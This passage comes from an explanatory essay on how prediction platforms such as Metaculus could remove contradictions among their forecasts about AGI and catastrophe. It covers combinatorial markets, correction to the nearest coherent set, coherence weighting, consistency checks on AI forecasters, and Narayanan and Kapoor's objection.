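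Contradictory prices also occur in prediction markets on topics other than AI. Rothschild and Pennock (2014), in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, found persistent misalignments between the prices of logically related contracts.

### One market for all the questions

A platform could avoid the problem by not having separate prices at all. In the design by Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, an automated market maker keeps one probability distribution over every combination of answers, and anyone can change any part of it. A trader who changes an outcome's probability from *p* to *q* receives

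b × ln(q ÷ p)

if that outcome happens, where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* sets the size of the stakes. The amount is negative if the trader lowered the probability. No second trader has to take the other side, so the market can work even when only one person knows anything about a question.

Take the invented forecasts from earlier, with a 40% chance of AGI before 2035, a 25% risk of catastrophe if it comes that early and a 10% risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is 16%. In a combinatorial market, each trade has consequences for the other forecasts:

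| Trade | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Raise the chance of early AGI from 40% to 60% | Overall risk rises to 19% |
| Raise the risk given early AGI from 25% to 40% | Overall risk rises to 22%; the chance of early AGI stays at 40% |
| Raise the overall risk from 16% to 32% | The chance of early AGI rises to 44% |

With *b* at 100 mana, the trader in the second row gains 47 if early AGI leads to catastrophe and loses 22 if it doesn't. If AGI doesn't come early, they neither gain nor lose.

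Hanson and colleagues built two such markets with funding from IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The first, DAGGRE, covered foreign affairs. It ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month, according to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016). DAGGRE added its combinatorial features after it launched. In the example from *Combo Markets, Live!*, users could assume that Syria would use chemical weapons and then change the forecast chance that foreign armies would fight there. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and aimed for ten times as many questions and users, but has since closed.

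The main technical difficulty is the number of combinations. If all 33 questions in Metaculus's series on the five years after AGI had yes-or-no answers, there would be about 8.6 billion possible sets of answers. DAGGRE and SciCast made this manageable by assuming that most questions affect each other only through a few intermediate ones. Users could therefore make only some kinds of conditional bet, although SciCast let them add links if they bet enough to cover the extra computation. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, reported that their method easily handled live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000. The software also calculates the least a trader could end up with and lets them use that amount for new bets. On a site like this, the 79.8 mana in the Manifold example would be available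 for other bets.

There is less evidence that these markets are more accurate. Hanson wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments had confirmed their accuracy, but he invented them, and laboratory experiments can't test forecasts over 70 years. DAGGRE paid its users a total of $3,000 a month for activity, not accuracy, and one commenter on *Combo Markets, Live!* objected that users could play safe by betting on easy questions and avoiding hard ones.

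A combinatorial market for AGI could not publish both the 30% and the 1% unless traders also believed that people would survive nearly every catastrophe. But someone would first have to choose one definition of AGI for all the questions. Linking the questions would also spread mistakes. One rich trader with a bad AGI forecast could move every catastrophe forecast on the site without making any of the forecasts contradict each other.

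### Finding the nearest coherent forecasts

Metaculus could keep its separate questions and correct the answers afterwards. In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed replacing a contradictory set of forecasts with the closest coherent set, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

Suppose a crowd gives a 10% chance of early AGI followed by a catastrophe, a 6% chance of a catastrophe without early AGI, and a 7% chance of a catastrophe overall. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 16%, which is nine points too many. The smallest correction spreads the nine points equally:

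| Forecast | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI and a catastrophe | 10% | 7% |
| Catastrophe without early AGI | 6% | 3% |
| Any catastrophe | 7% | 10% |

The corrected forecasts are certain to get a better total Brier score, because the sum of squared errors falls by 0.0027 whether there is a catastrophe after early AGI, a catastrophe without early AGI, or no catastrophe. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues proved in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that their faster version of the method also has this property. The 0.0027 gain is tiny, which helps explain why few people look for contradictions. A forecaster who moves from 70% to 71% on one question that resolves yes gains more than twice as much.

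The total can improve even when some individual forecasts get worse. If 7% was the right overall risk, for example, the correction made that forecast less accurate. The corrected figures also depend on how much weight each forecast gets. Predd and colleagues weight each forecast by the number of people who made it, so if ten times as many people had forecast the overall risk, the corrected figures would be 5.7%, 1.7% and 7.4%.

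The choice of weights matters even more with very small probabilities. Suppose someone accepts Metaculus's implied 30% risk of existential catastrophe and its 1% forecast for extinction, and thinks one in five of the catastrophes would kill everyone. Extinction should then be at least 6%. With equal weights, the nearest coherent set is about 29% for existential catastrophe, 19% for the share that kills everyone and 5.5% for extinction. Almost all of the change is to the 1%, because cutting the 30% by one point would lower the product by only 0.2 points. The correction therefore mostly changes a forecast from 1,700 people and barely changes the one in five, which someone made up. The guarantee of a better score doesn't cover this example either, since it includes a conditional probability.

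Predd and colleagues tested their method on five sets of forecasts from groups of 17 to 47 people, on subjects such as share prices, basketball games and Houston house prices. The method had a lower Brier score than simple averaging in all five. On share prices, people's original forecasts scored 0.309 on average, simple averaging reduced that to 0.286, and the coherent combination to 0.245. But answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the students making those forecasts knew very little about the shares, and much of the improvement may have come from moderating bad guesses.

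*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) compares correcting people's forecasts before combining them, after combining them, and in the same step. Outsiders can only correct the published Metaculus figures, but Metaculus could correct each forecaster's answers before combining them. That would remove contradictions within each person's answers, but not those created by taking medians, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe, who were each already coherent.

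### Giving consistent people more say

A platform could also use contradictions to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues gave more weight to people whose answers were more coherent, which reduced error by up to 30% compared with simple averaging.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed that work in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to find out why it succeeds. The 58 participants, all psychology students, had rated statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. One group saw the statements on each topic together, and the other saw them far apart. Weighting by coherence helped more when the statements were far apart, probably because someone who knows it was Armstrong gives coherent answers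 without trying, whereas someone who is guessing forgets their earlier numbers. When the statements are together, anybody can make the numbers add up. Coherence on *other* topics was a poor guide, so the method seems to detect knowledge of the topic rather than general ability.

This is discouraging for AGI forecasting, where nobody knows the answer the way people know about Armstrong. Someone can be perfectly coherent while putting every catastrophe at 0.1%, or while being certain of doom. Coherence weighting could favour people with extreme views because they have fewer numbers to reconcile.

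A simpler remedy is to ask each person at once for the chance of AGI in each period, the risk if it comes then, and the chance of extinction. The site would show the total risk these answers imply and let people revise their answers. It could then average everyone's probability for each combination of events, such as "AGI in the 2030s and a catastrophe", and calculate the conditional risks from those averages. This would make the published figures coherent, and they would all come from the same people on the same date.

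The disadvantage is that the form would help everyone give coherent forecasts, so coherence would no longer be a sign of knowledge. The form would also be long, and many people would skip parts of it. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* describes a way to combine forecasts from people who answer only some questions, so the site could still use incomplete tables.

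### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans, and they could fill in the whole table every day. Whether their answers would be consistent seems to depend on how people ask. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked the consistency of the probabilities that AI models gave to the possible outcomes of a single event, and most models did very well. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, about related events in separate queries, and its answers often contradicted each other.

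They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for each group of related questions and produce new forecasts. They tested this and several alternatives on 1,587 questions from mid-2026:

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, trained for accuracy and consistency | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, without the training for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
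| The same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction, but one made the forecasts only slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. Training for consistency didn't measurably improve accuracy, since the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement depended on the reasoning behind the forecasts, which the published Metaculus medians don't include.

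Consistency can still help to identify good forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that consistency on conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy. But not every check works. One tests whether the probabilities given to an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, which a forecaster can pass by answering 50% to everything. AI models that did better on this check tended to be more accurate on questions from forecasting platforms (a correlation of 0.60) but less accurate on questions based on news articles (−0.36).

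### Coherent forecasts with no evidence behind them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise an objection that none of these remedies addresses. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound basis for any of the numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is much help in estimating whether humans would lose control of a superintelligence. There is also no reliable theory to calculate from. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.

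A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1%. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet the other would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting a better score under the logarithmic rule, which Metaculus uses, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

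They also think the logarithmic score encourages people to exaggerate small risks, because giving 0% to something that happens brings an infinite penalty. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the top of their range. That goes too far, because someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 1.05%. But many people might well play safe and report a higher number.

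If the objection is right, a platform could remove every contradiction and still publish risks that are all ten times too high or too low, because making forecasts consistent doesn't add the missing evidence. But finding a contradiction doesn't require a reference class, a track record, a particular view about AI or a wait until 2100. If Metaculus's five-year extinction forecast from autumn 2025 applies whenever AGI arrives, then at least one of that forecast, the AGI dates and the 1% for extinction by 2100 was wrong.
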